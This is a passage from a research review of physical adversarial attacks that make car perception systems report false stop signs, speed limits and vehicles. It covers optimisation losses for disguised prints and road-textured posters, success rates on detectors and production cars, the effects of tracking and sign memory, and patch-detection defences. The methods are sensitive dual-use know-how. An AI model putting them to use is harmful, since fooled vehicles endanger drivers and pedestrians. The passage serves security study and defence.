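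At each step, a computer generates a picture and runs a detector on it. If the detector reports the target sign, the computer crops the picture to that sign. Without this step, the optimisation can waste effort on creating extra signs in the picture's background. The computer then varies the view, pastes the sign into a photograph of a real scene and calculates

L = L_s + λ · L_d

L_d = average over the k boxes that best overlap the pasted sign of [max(0, T − c)]²

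L_s = 1 − similarity between CLIP's features for the image and for the masked prompt

T is the detection threshold and c is a box's score for the target sign, so a box adds to L_d only while its score is too low for the detector to report it. The masked prompt is the original prompt without the sign's name. If the attacker asks for a stop sign with a ghost painted on it, the masked prompt mentions only the ghost. In this example, L_d rewards pictures that the detector reports as a stop sign, while L_s rewards pictures that CLIP matches to a ghost. The constant λ sets their relative weight.

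This formula uses CLIP in place of a human viewer. When Ma and colleagues removed L_s, the attack still succeeded in 88.6% of simulated scenes, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP". When they removed L_d, the success rate fell to 0.9%.

An attacker can also choose what the print should resemble. One version of DiffSign starts from noise that would reproduce a chosen picture, such as a logo. This reduced the success rate for stop signs from 82.2% to 66.9%. Another version starts from a picture of the target sign and changes part of it, for example by replacing a speed limit's number with a robot. This raised the success rate from 14.6% to 82.5% for Chinese speed-limit signs, which were unfamiliar to the generator. However, the resulting print probably keeps much of the sign's layout, which makes it easier for people to recognise.

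The posters succeeded in 83.3% of the frames the team filmed, across both signs and all distances, angles and lighting conditions. In simulated scenes, eight detectors reported DiffSign's false stop sign 82.7% of the time on average. The average was 17.0% for Zhao's poster and 15.3% for pictures that Ma and colleagues made with Sato's method and their own prompts. Those pictures were small and rotated, and the scenes were varied, so the low rate is consistent with what Xing and colleagues found in street photographs.

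DiffSign also worked on two production cars from different manufacturers. The team drove each car past the prints ten times per test, with the print either straight ahead or to one side. In 97% of passes, the car displayed the false sign, which was either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. These tests did not include the false stop sign.

### What 121 people thought of the posters

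For several kinds of print, Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether the image contained a real sign of the target type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. The second question comes closer to testing whether people would dismiss a print as decoration.

| Image | Contains a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 90% | – |
| Method of Sato and colleagues, with "STOP" visible | 68% | 63% |
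| Method of Sato and colleagues, without "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 21% | 12% |
| Jia and colleagues | – | 14% |
| DiffSign, by Ma and colleagues | 21% | 41% |

People were no less likely to see a stop sign in DiffSign's image than in Zhao's abstract poster. More people found DiffSign's image ordinary, which the team credited to familiar subjects such as pandas, but 59% still did not think it likely to appear in daily life.

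Some of the 41% may have found the image ordinary because they took it for a real sign, as probably happened with the pictures that read "STOP". The disguise worked in both respects for people who found the image ordinary and did not see a real sign in it. Their share is between 20%, if everyone who saw a real sign also found the image ordinary, and 41%, if none of them did. For Zhao's poster, the share is at most 12%.

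A further test with 100 people supports Sato's finding about text. When only the text was wrong, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of DiffSign's images and the detector reported one in 82% of them. When only the shape was wrong, the figures were 35% and 62%. With all four features wrong, they were 16% and 54%. Changing all four features instead of just the text lowered the detector's rate by 28 percentage points and human recognition by only three. Each kind of change was tested with three designs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large gap between people and the detector when only the text was wrong is consistent with the earlier study.

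### Vehicles that are only prints on the road

Text is a convenient way to disguise a stop sign because people rely on it and detectors mostly ignore it. Vehicles have no equivalent feature, and research on false vehicles has used optimisation instead. It targets 3D detectors, which estimate the position, size and direction of objects around a car. The detectors in these studies convert camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings.

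In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack against Vision-based BEV Space 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised a single flat poster that, when laid on the road, makes vision-based 3D object detectors report an object that is not there. It was meant to work across many scenes, distances and viewpoints. They described the poster, later called AdvPoster, as looking like "meaningless graffiti", which implies that people would dismiss it as decoration. Some of the same researchers later judged it far too conspicuous. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) described AdvRoad, a method meant to make posters that look like the road itself, so that drivers would not notice them.

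The first stage of AdvRoad trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, n, into a poster. The team photographed roads from a drone and cut the pictures into more than 2,000 patches, each covering about 2 by 4 metres. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these patches from the generator's posters. The generator learns to minimise

L_G = L_cls + 0.1 · L_obj

L_cls is low when the discriminator classifies the poster as a photograph of a road. L_obj is low when the 3D detector reports a vehicle at the poster's position. As in DPatch, L_obj is the detector's training loss with false labels. The team covered the real objects in each training image so that the loss would depend mainly on the poster. They trained the two networks in turn, so the discriminator kept improving as the posters became more realistic.

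The second stage adapts the poster to a particular place. The generator stays fixed, and the computer starts with random numbers n, puts the resulting poster at random positions in a picture of the scene and repeatedly updates

n ← n − α · (gradient of L_obj with respect to n)

The gradient measures how each number affects the loss, and α sets the step size. The computer makes 30 updates and keeps n within a fixed distance of its starting value so that the poster still looks like road.

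### Putting a flat print into a camera image

Both stages depend on predicting how a poster on the ground would look through a car's camera. Resizing and rotating the poster, as many earlier attacks do, isn't enough, because a flat object on the road looks shorter and narrower towards its far end.

The computer first sets the positions of the poster's four corners in three-dimensional space. It then uses the camera's position and lens properties to calculate where those corners appear in the image, which gives a four-sided area. Each pixel in that area corresponds to a line of sight from the camera. The computer uses the road's approximate height to calculate where that line meets the ground and which point of the poster lies there. It gives the pixel the poster's colour at that point, blending neighbouring colours where necessary. The calculation also works in reverse, so the optimisation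 can trace an error in the detector's output back to the poster and then to n.

Enlarging the poster has a limited effect because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground and a poster 2 metres wide and 4 metres long begins 7 metres ahead. The poster takes up about 13 degrees of the view horizontally but only 4 degrees vertically, and extra length at the far end adds very few pixels. In one of the team's tests, enlarging the poster from 1.5 by 3 metres to 2 by 4 metres raised the success rate from 31.3% to 62.6%, but adding another metre of length raised it only to 67.6%.

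### Road posters against photographs of vehicles

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues simulated posters at two positions in each of 1,000 driving scenes, for a total of 2,000 placements 7 to 10 metres from the car. A placement counted as a success if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. They repeated the test with bare road, random patterns and photographs of real vehicles printed as posters of the same size.

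| Detector | Bare road | Random pattern | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
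| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

The networks ResNet50 and Swin extract features from the camera images. AdvRoad succeeded in 37.3% to 62.6% of placements, compared with 6.3% to 45.1% for the photographs. The optimised patterns were therefore more effective than a picture of the object, even though they no longer showed it. On one detector, however, the difference was only four percentage points.

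The team used lenient criteria, counting detections with a confidence as low as 0.1 and allowing a false vehicle to be centred at the end of a 4-metre poster. When they required the false vehicle to be centred within half a metre of the poster's centre, AdvRoad's success rate fell to between 8.2% and 28.8%. They argued that the exact position matters little if a car might brake for any obstacle nearby.

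AdvRoad's advantage over the photographs also depends on adapting each poster to its scene. On the ResNet50 version of BEVDet, posters taken straight from the trained generator succeeded 23.4% of the time, less than the photographs' 30.4%. To reach the rates in the table, an attacker would need access to the detector and a picture of the site in advance.

Without access to the target detector, the attack was much weaker. The team generated 500 posters, chose the ten that worked best on one detector and tried them on the others. Posters made for one version of BEVDet succeeded 25.5% of the time on a closely related detector, but the lowest success rate for any pair of detectors was 2.4%.

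### The price of looking like tarmac

The table also shows how much the disguise lowers the success rate. AdvPoster, which doesn't have to look like anything, succeeded in 82.6% to 92.7% of placements. The two kinds of poster differ in design as well as appearance, so the team ran a more direct comparison by training AdvRoad's generator without the discriminator. Its success rate rose to between 70.1% and 86.8%, a gain of 18 to 48 percentage points depending on the detector. However, the posters lost their road texture, and the generator produced nearly the same pattern whatever numbers it received.

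In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), patches from a diffusion model also lost their natural look when no text prompt guided the optimisation. If the loss measures only the attack's success, the pattern can drift towards colours and shapes that people would find strange.

Wang and colleagues used LPIPS, rather than human judgments, to measure how noticeable AdvRoad's posters were. LPIPS compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and a lower score means the scene with the poster is more similar to the scene without it. On the ResNet50 version of BEVDet, AdvRoad scored 0.147, compared with 0.193 for AdvPoster and 0.207 for the photographs.

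Within one set of images, this supports the claim that AdvRoad blends in better, but we can't tell from the score whether it blends in well enough. Random patterns scored about 0.13 in the images used with BEVFormer, lower than AdvRoad's score on BEVDet, even though random colours don't look like tarmac. The score also rises with the size of the poster, so it partly measures how much of the road has changed.

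Another drawback was limited success in the physical test, which used a camera mounted on a platform, a detector trained for that setup and one AdvRoad poster printed on banner fabric. The detector reported a false vehicle in 49.4% of cases in sunlight (170 of 344), 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Creases and partial covering reduced the rate less than shade did, to 40.2% and 43.8% respectively.

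According to the team, the printed poster was sensitive to lighting because it resembles the road. It relies on subtle colours that shade, reflections and printing errors can spoil, while AdvPoster's vivid colours survive better. The fabric did not match the road's colour exactly, so the printed poster was less well disguised than the simulated ones. The team suggested using canvas to hide it better. They did not test it at night or in rain, when they expected both kinds of poster to perform poorly.

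### What would count as innocuous on a street

| Work | What the disguise was meant to achieve | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | people do not recognise a stop sign | 82 people |
| Xing and colleagues | people dismiss the print as abstract art | a language model |
| Ma and colleagues | people do not recognise the sign and find the image ordinary | 121 people |
| AdvRoad, by Wang and colleagues | drivers do not notice the poster | a computed similarity score |

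There is reasonably good evidence that the disguised prints meet the least demanding standard, since most participants in both studies denied that they were real stop signs. Only one question, about daily life, tested whether the prints could pass as decoration, and most people answered it unfavourably. Nobody measured whether people would notice a road poster at all, so "invisible" describes only the researchers' aim.

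The studies with people could overestimate or underestimate how innocuous the prints look. Participants knew that they were looking for a sign, so they may have recognised prints that a busy pedestrian would ignore. But they judged images on a screen and did not have to decide whether to report a strange poster or take it down. A better test would put prints along a street or in a driving simulator and ask people afterwards what they remembered.

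How innocuous a print must look also depends on how long it has to stay in place. Someone targeting one car at a known time might need a poster to survive for only a few minutes, and it may be enough that nobody recognises a stop sign in it. A poster meant to affect passing traffic for weeks has to look unremarkable to every resident, police officer and maintenance worker who sees it. An image that 59% of people find out of place, as with DiffSign, may not last that long.

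## Would a real car act on a sign or obstacle that does not exist?

Production cars have displayed signs that do not exist, but this does not show that they would brake for them. Ma's and Sato's teams checked only the cars' screens when they tested their prints on cars. A false detection has to pass through several more pieces of software before it changes how a car drives. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, a planner chooses what the car should do, and a controller works the brakes and steering. Some cars also keep signs in memory, and some may check the camera against a map or another sensor. Any of these steps could remove a false object, but memory can also make one last longer.

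An attack succeeds at the system level if the complete product acts on the false result, for example by showing a false speed limit or stopping the car. This can happen much more or much less often than success on single frames.

### Why a detector's errors may not reach the brakes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured the difference for disappearance attacks in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed altered stop signs and filmed them along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres away. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, then gave a simulated car the same detection rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers, and it approached the signs at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

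The most successful pattern hid the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances, but the simulated car never drove past the stop line with any pattern in ten runs at each speed. Braking from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, and the detectors usually found the sign before the car got that close. With Zhao's disappearance pattern, for example, YOLOv3 detected the sign in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker was already following it when the car had to brake.

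Most of the 71.2% was also due to distance. The detector in that test, YOLO v2, never detected even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same scoring, the unaltered sign would count as hidden 66.4% of the time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter to a moving car, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. A creation attack must instead produce enough detections for the tracker to accept the sign, early enough for the car to respond, but it doesn't have to fool the detector at every distance.

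### How tracking removes brief false objects

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common type of tracker that predicts each object's position in the next frame from its past movement, then looks for a detected box that overlaps with the prediction. The tracker starts following a new object only after the detector has reported it in several consecutive frames, which filters out occasional false detections. It drops an object only after a much longer run of frames without a match, because detectors also sometimes miss real objects.

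With the cited settings, a tracker starts following an object after 0.2 seconds of detections and drops it after 2 seconds of misses. At 30 frames per second, an attacker needs 6 consecutive detections to create a false object, but 60 consecutive misses to hide one that is already tracked. If each frame is independent, an attack that hides the object in 98% of frames has only about a 30% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

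The same kind of calculation shows how much tracking hinders a creation attack. The table uses the lowest and highest per-frame success rates of the 2018 stickers, plus 50% for comparison. Ninety frames is three seconds of video.

| Frame success rate | Chance that six given frames all succeed | Chance of at least one run of six in 90 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 51% |
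| 79% | 24% | over 99.9% |

Tracking would therefore stop most weak attacks but very few strong ones. However, real frames are not independent, so successes tend to occur in consecutive frames. A pattern that works in only 25% of frames overall may work in every frame along one short stretch of road.

The 2018 stickers would have had far fewer than 90 frames in which to fool the detector. Eykholt's team filmed them from within 3 metres, a distance that a car at 30 mph covers in about seven frames. The stickers would have to work in nearly all of those frames before the tracker accepted the sign, and by then the car would be passing them.

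Because the tracker allows for missed detections, it can keep a false object after the detector stops reporting it. An attack that succeeds for six frames, or 0.2 seconds, can keep the false object in the system for about two more seconds.

Jia and colleagues thought creating a new track for a false object would be very difficult, so they moved the track of a real one. Suppose a car is parked beside the road. In one frame, the attack removes the detector's box around the car and creates a similar box slightly closer to the road. The tracker matches the false box to the parked car, calculates that the car is moving into the lane, and may keep predicting that movement for two seconds. On 20 clips of real driving, the attack needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded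 at most 25% of the time.

That attack combines creation and disappearance. It would be hard to reproduce with a printed sticker because the researchers calculated the pattern separately for each video frame.

Some newer trackers carry a learned description of each object from frame to frame instead of matching detected boxes afterwards. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes an attack on five of them. These trackers can follow only a fixed number of objects, and the attack fills the available places with false objects that persist. It lowered a standard tracking score by up to about 30 points. The physical version of the attack simulates interference with the camera by sound or electromagnetic signals, so the result doesn't show that a printed pattern could do the same.

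### Signs that stay in a car's memory

Tracking discards an object within seconds, but three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* kept signs in memory for at least a minute. The four were among five models the paper lists, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. The team had agreed with the manufacturers not to disclose which four it tested or which result belongs to which car.

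The researchers parked each car, held an ordinary traffic sign at the roadside in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. In every run, three of the cars behaved as though the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and a stop sign was displayed until the car had passed it. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, never kept one in memory, even for the shortest wait.

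Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization, because the car clears a sign when it reaches a particular place rather than after a set time. The design is sensible because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and a driver approaching a stop sign needs the warning even if a lorry blocks the camera's view. But it also means that an attacker needs to fool the camera only briefly with a printed or projected sign.

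### One success or an unbroken series

Wang and colleagues turned this behaviour into two measures of system-level success. They divide the car's approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign:

m = d / (v · t)

Here d is the distance from which the detector can find a real sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so if t is half a second, m is between four and five.

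A disappearance attack has to succeed in every segment, because the car will remember the sign if the detector finds it in even one. If f₁ is the attack's success rate in the first segment, f₂ in the second and so on, the chance of hiding the sign from the whole system is

f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

A creation attack has to succeed in only one segment. It fails only if it fails in all of them, so its chance of success is

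1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time in each of five segments. The chance of hiding a sign in all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, while the chance of creating one in at least one segment is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The two attacks would look equally good if judged by single frames.

| Success rate in each of five segments | Disappearance, whole approach | Creation, whole approach |
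|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges, such as 5 to 10 metres, which may not match the memory segments. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the factor for each measured range to the power m/n, where m is the number of memory segments and n is the number of measured ranges. With four segments and two ranges, for example, each measured rate counts twice.

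They also prove that creation is never harder than disappearance when both have the same success rates in every segment, because an attack that succeeds in all segments has also succeeded in at least one.

A disappearance attack and a creation attack can have the same average success rate but opposite outcomes. Suppose each attack never works in the far half of the car's approach and always works in the near half, so its average success rate is 50%. The disappearance attack would always fail, because the car would memorise the sign in the far half, while the creation attack would always succeed.

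### Zhao's attacks, measured again

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to printed stop-sign attacks from earlier papers. They filmed each print outdoors from up to 30 metres away, then averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memorising times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors that were not used to make the patterns.

| Zhao's attack | Average frame success rate | Calculated system-level success |
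|---|---|---|
| Disappearance, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Disappearance, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Creation, white-box | about 29% | 87.6% |
| Creation, transfer | below 38.9% | 64.2% |

The white-box disappearance attack had about three times the frame success rate of the creation attack. But the creation attack was nearly twice as successful by the system-level measure, and about five times as successful in transfer attacks.

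Other disappearance attacks fared worse than Zhao's. In the white-box tests, the pattern from Eykholt's team hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but had a calculated system-level success of only 6.6%. For the pattern that Jia's team published in 2022, the figures were 47.5% and 5.2%. That pattern hid the sign in 88.9% of frames from the last 5 metres but in only 3.1% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away, so the car would almost certainly have memorised the sign at that distance.

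Zhao's nested pattern, which has a short-range design inside a long-range one, also adds less under the new measures. Wang and colleagues used the Eykholt team's method to make creation posters with and without the nesting. Nesting raised the average frame success rate by 22 percentage points, from under 70% to over 80%, and helped at every distance. Calculated system-level success rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster would almost always have fooled a car with this kind of memory at some point as the car approached.

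### How far to trust the creation figures

The 87.6% and 64.2% figures did not come from tests on cars. Wang and colleagues tested printed attacks on the four cars, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and source model, but all were disappearance attacks. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

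Those failures fit the idea that memory protects against disappearance attacks, but poor transfer of the patterns to the cars' detectors would also explain them, and it would hurt creation attacks too. The low test speed also gave the cars many more chances to detect and memorise a sign than they would have on a normal road. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach took more than 20 seconds.

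The creation figures also depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign. The parked-car test showed that one second is enough for three of the cars, but it did not show whether a much shorter time would be enough. Suppose a poster works in 29% of frames at every distance along a 30-metre stretch, and the car is travelling at 30 mph. If memorising takes one second, there are about two segments and the formula gives a 54% chance of success. If it takes 0.05 seconds, or one frame at 20 frames per second, there are about 45 segments and success is almost certain. Averaging over this range of times gives a single figure, but the correct value for a particular car could be well above or below it.

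Multiplying the rates also treats the segments as independent. In practice, print quality and glare from the sun may affect every segment of an approach in the same way. In the five-segment example, if all the segments always succeeded or failed together, creation and disappearance would both succeed 50% of the time. If the segments only tended to succeed or fail together, creation would succeed between 50% and 96.9% of the time. Creation would still be at least as easy as disappearance, but its advantage could be much smaller than the formula gives.

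The best direct support comes from the two production cars that displayed false signs in tests by Ma and colleagues. The team moved the car away after each run to clear its memory, so that one success could not count again in the next run. Based on another calculation rather than a test on a car, they also argue that memory could give their false stop sign system-level success every time, even at night, when it worked in fewer than half of frames.

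It is also unclear how many cars have this kind of memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all the sales of five brands, but tested one model from each of four, and two models from the same brand may use different software.

A car might also filter out false signs by checking each detection against a map of where signs stand. Of the 13 brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only cameras, not maps, on their websites and in their manuals, although a manual may not describe everything the software does. An out-of-date map also cannot show that a sign is false, because road workers often put up temporary signs.

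If a false pattern covers or stands near a real sign, the result may depend on which detection the car keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if the car keeps the first sign it memorises, the furthest segment matters most. If later detections replace earlier ones, the nearest segment determines which speed limit the driver sees. They did not test which rule the cars follow.

### A sign can appear on the display and still come too late

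A false detection at any distance may be enough to change a speed limit display, because the car shows the limit only as it passes the sign. A car that has to stop at a sign needs to detect it much earlier.

Ma and colleagues tested this in Carla, a driving simulator, with a complete driving system that stops for stop signs. They ran each attack ten times from different starting positions. The car stopped in all ten runs for a false sign made with their method, DiffSign. It never stopped for Zhao's poster or for pictures made by Sato's method, even those with the word "STOP" on them. The team attributed these failures to the system recognising the other prints only at short range, too late to act on them.

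Their outdoor footage supports this explanation. With YOLOv3 as the detector, Zhao's poster worked only from about 15 metres away, while DiffSign's worked from 30. A car travelling at 30 mph needs roughly 15 metres to brake, and covers nearly 3 more while a tracker waits for six detections, so it would pass Zhao's poster before it could stop.

These results do not contradict the 87.6% that Wang and colleagues calculated for the same poster, because the two teams defined success differently. Wang's team counted a success if a false sign entered the car's memory at any point in the approach, while Ma's team required the car to stop. The nested pattern adds almost nothing by Wang's measure, but any design that extends an attack's range could be valuable by Ma's.

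A late detection can still cause harm. If the car detects a sign too late to stop for it, the planner might brake hard anyway or ignore the sign. The simulated car ignored it, but another manufacturer's software may respond differently.

### What happened with production cars

Before anyone tested a creation attack on a car, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) showed that patterns made on one model could fool a commercial sign reader. The researchers altered speed-limit signs to make the car read a different number, which is a misclassification attack. They added a colour penalty to the method in *DARTS* so that the changes came out in shades of grey and looked more like dirt or sun damage.

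The team could not see inside the car's software and expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on it. Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they first showed about 1,500 designs on a television. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and at angles of up to 45 degrees, then ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to make the designs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it recognised the original sign. They hand-picked the signs to print from this group.

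The researchers put the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h, recording the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. Around 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The 40% includes signs that unexpectedly made the sign reader freeze for about a minute. Signs that the car did not react to at all counted as failures.

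The 40% covers only the designs left after the team had discarded most of the 1,500, so it is not the success rate of a typical design. It still shows that an attacker can screen patterns on a substitute model to find ones that work on a closed commercial system. The same approach could help a creation attack, but Morgulis and colleagues started with real speed-limit signs, which the car was already built to detect. An abstract print would also have to make the car detect a sign where there is none.

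Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a test that came closer to a creation attack. It reports that stickers on the road led a Tesla into the lane for oncoming traffic. The stickers created a false lane marking, and Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, uses lane markings to steer.

According to the lab's full technical paper, also called *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, the team first tried to make a real lane disappear. In edited camera images, strong noise over the lane line worked, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches placed around the line removed the left lane from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lane lines, which would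 make it good at recognising a lane from incomplete markings.

They then tried to use that ability against the car. In an edited image, three tiny squares on the road made the system report a lane with high confidence. For the physical test, the team stuck a few small markers on the ground at a junction and let the car steer itself across. The car treated the markers as a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across the junction, it mistook the real left-hand line for its right-hand one and moved into the oncoming lane.

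Tencent Keen Security Lab does not give a success rate or say how many times it ran the test. Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions, although the lab describes a physical test and includes a photograph taken from inside the car. They may define real driving differently. A line of stickers also resembles a lane marking more than an abstract poster resembles a stop sign, so the car's mistake is easier to understand. Still, the false object changed where the car drove, not just what appeared on a screen. The test is also an example, from a commercial system, of a creation attack that needed less conspicuous material than a disappearance attack.

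The lab also made the car's automatic wipers start in dry weather by showing a computer-generated texture on a television in front of the windscreen. A neural network estimated the probability of rain, and the software started the wipers when the estimate was high enough. The wiper system skipped the tracking and planning that follow the detection of an object on the road, so little could stop a false result from starting the wipers.

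Tesla replied that drivers would not face a television in front of the windscreen. It said the lane test was not a real-world concern either, because drivers can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so.

### False obstacles and the driver's response

There is less evidence that real cars would act on false obstacles than on false signs. The physical test of AdvRoad's road posters did not measure whether a car would brake. A camera-only car might have little to check such a detection against. A car with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect that the road ahead is empty, but its response would depend on how its software handles conflicting sensor data.

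University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can disrupt software that estimates distance from camera images. Repeated patterns like these could make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is and manoeuvre unexpectedly. An obstacle that seems much closer than it is could affect the vehicle's planner in a similar way to one that does not exist, although this is not a creation attack in the usual sense because the obstacle is real.

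If a car does act on a false object, the outcome also depends on the driver and the car's other safety systems. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, and found that timely action by drivers and automatic mechanisms was important for preventing accidents, but that different interventions could conflict. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car from hitting something, but it does not stop a car from braking for a false stop sign. The driver would have to notice the mistake and accelerate, possibly with another vehicle close behind.

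### Real incidents

None of these vehicle studies documents a malicious use of a printed creation pattern. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Keen Lab's report. But an isolated attack might be hard to recognise, because a driver whose car briefly showed the wrong speed limit would probably assume the software had made an ordinary mistake.

People have interfered with self-driving cars by simpler means. Tangermann (November 2026) reported in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver had been stopping Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling his own car in front of them, then trapping them with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. The taxis' software treats cones as marking an area they must not enter. According to the article, he did this to dozens of vehicles, and the district attorney's office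 decided not to press charges because there was no damage. The cones were real and the taxis identified them correctly, so he only needed to know how the software responds to a cone.

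## How can a system tell that a reported object is not there?

A system can search the image for an adversarial pattern, check whether a reported object fits its surroundings, or compare the report with other frames and sensors. Each method catches some false objects but can also reject real ones.

Much of the research on defences concerns disappearance attacks, and not all of it applies to creation attacks. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that looks for boxes that score too low for the detector to report, because a patch that hides a person usually leaves some of these boxes. Near each one, the defence inserts a small picture, such as a zebra, designed so that a nearby adversarial patch will stop the detector from recognising it. If the detector misses the zebra, the system raises an alarm. If there are no low-scoring boxes, it accepts the image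 as safe. A sticker that creates a sign on a bare wall has no real object to hide, so it may never trigger the test.

### Detectors that look for patches

Braunegg and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN to find adversarial patches. Photographing enough prints for training would have cost too much, so they pasted digital patches into ordinary photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. They then tested the detector on the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, which were all designed to fool other models. The table gives its average precision in finding patches, on a scale from 0 to 1.

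| Patches used in training | Trained on patches and ordinary objects | Trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, high intensity only | 0.943 | 0.739 |
| Adversarial, varied intensity | 0.937 | 0.615 |
| Random noise | 0.936 | 0.478 |

When the training included ordinary objects, random noise worked almost as well as real adversarial patterns. The detector was apparently recognising bright, busy shapes with clear edges, whether or not they could fool a recognition model. This helps a defender who does not know what the next attack will look like. But the detector also gave false alarms for colourful, highly textured objects, and Braunegg and colleagues expected attackers to evade it by using colours and textures closer to natural scenes.

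Braunegg and colleagues also tried checking the ordinary detector's reports one at a time. On the test photographs, the detector made 4,428 reports with a confidence above 0.3, of which 273 were false objects on patches. One check switched off a random half of the units in a late layer, ran that part of the network several times, and measured how much the label probabilities varied. It separated false reports from the rest fairly well. The researchers suggested this worked because many of the false objects did not have the label the attacker wanted and lay close to the boundary between classes. If so, the check would be weaker against a pattern that reliably produces its intended label, which is the kind an attacker would choose.

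A third approach needs no examples of attacks. A network learns to compress and rebuild small squares of ordinary photographs, and the system flags any square the network rebuilds badly. This worked for patches, but the system also flagged leaves and other fine natural textures.

### Patches that look natural

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, tried to find patches disguised as natural images. They collected 9,266 images containing 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking, and trained a detector whose only category was "patch". During training, they sharpened each image, so that the patch and its surroundings had similar amounts of fine detail, and penalised the detector if its internal features changed:

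L_p = average over images x of ‖F(x) − F(x − ∇²x)‖²

F extracts the features, and x − ∇²x is the sharpened image. The penalty pushes the detector to find the patch by its pattern, not just because it is more detailed than its surroundings. Before the trained detector examines a new image, the system blurs areas it judges rich in natural content, so that the adversarial detail stands out.

NAPGuard's average precision on natural-looking patches was about 60 points higher than that of earlier methods, on a 100-point scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) explains that one earlier method, LGS, looks for areas with unusually strong changes between pixels and smooths them. LGS scored only 5.7 on a mixture of patches.

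NAPGuard did much worse on unfamiliar images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard scored 99.5 on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs used to train it, but only 43 to 58 on four collections of higher-resolution images. NAPGuard often drew too small a box around the patch or missed the patch entirely. PAD, another defence, blacks out suspected patches, but sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. Failing to detect small patches is a serious weakness for a car, because a roadside print takes up very little of the image when the car is still far enough away to stop.

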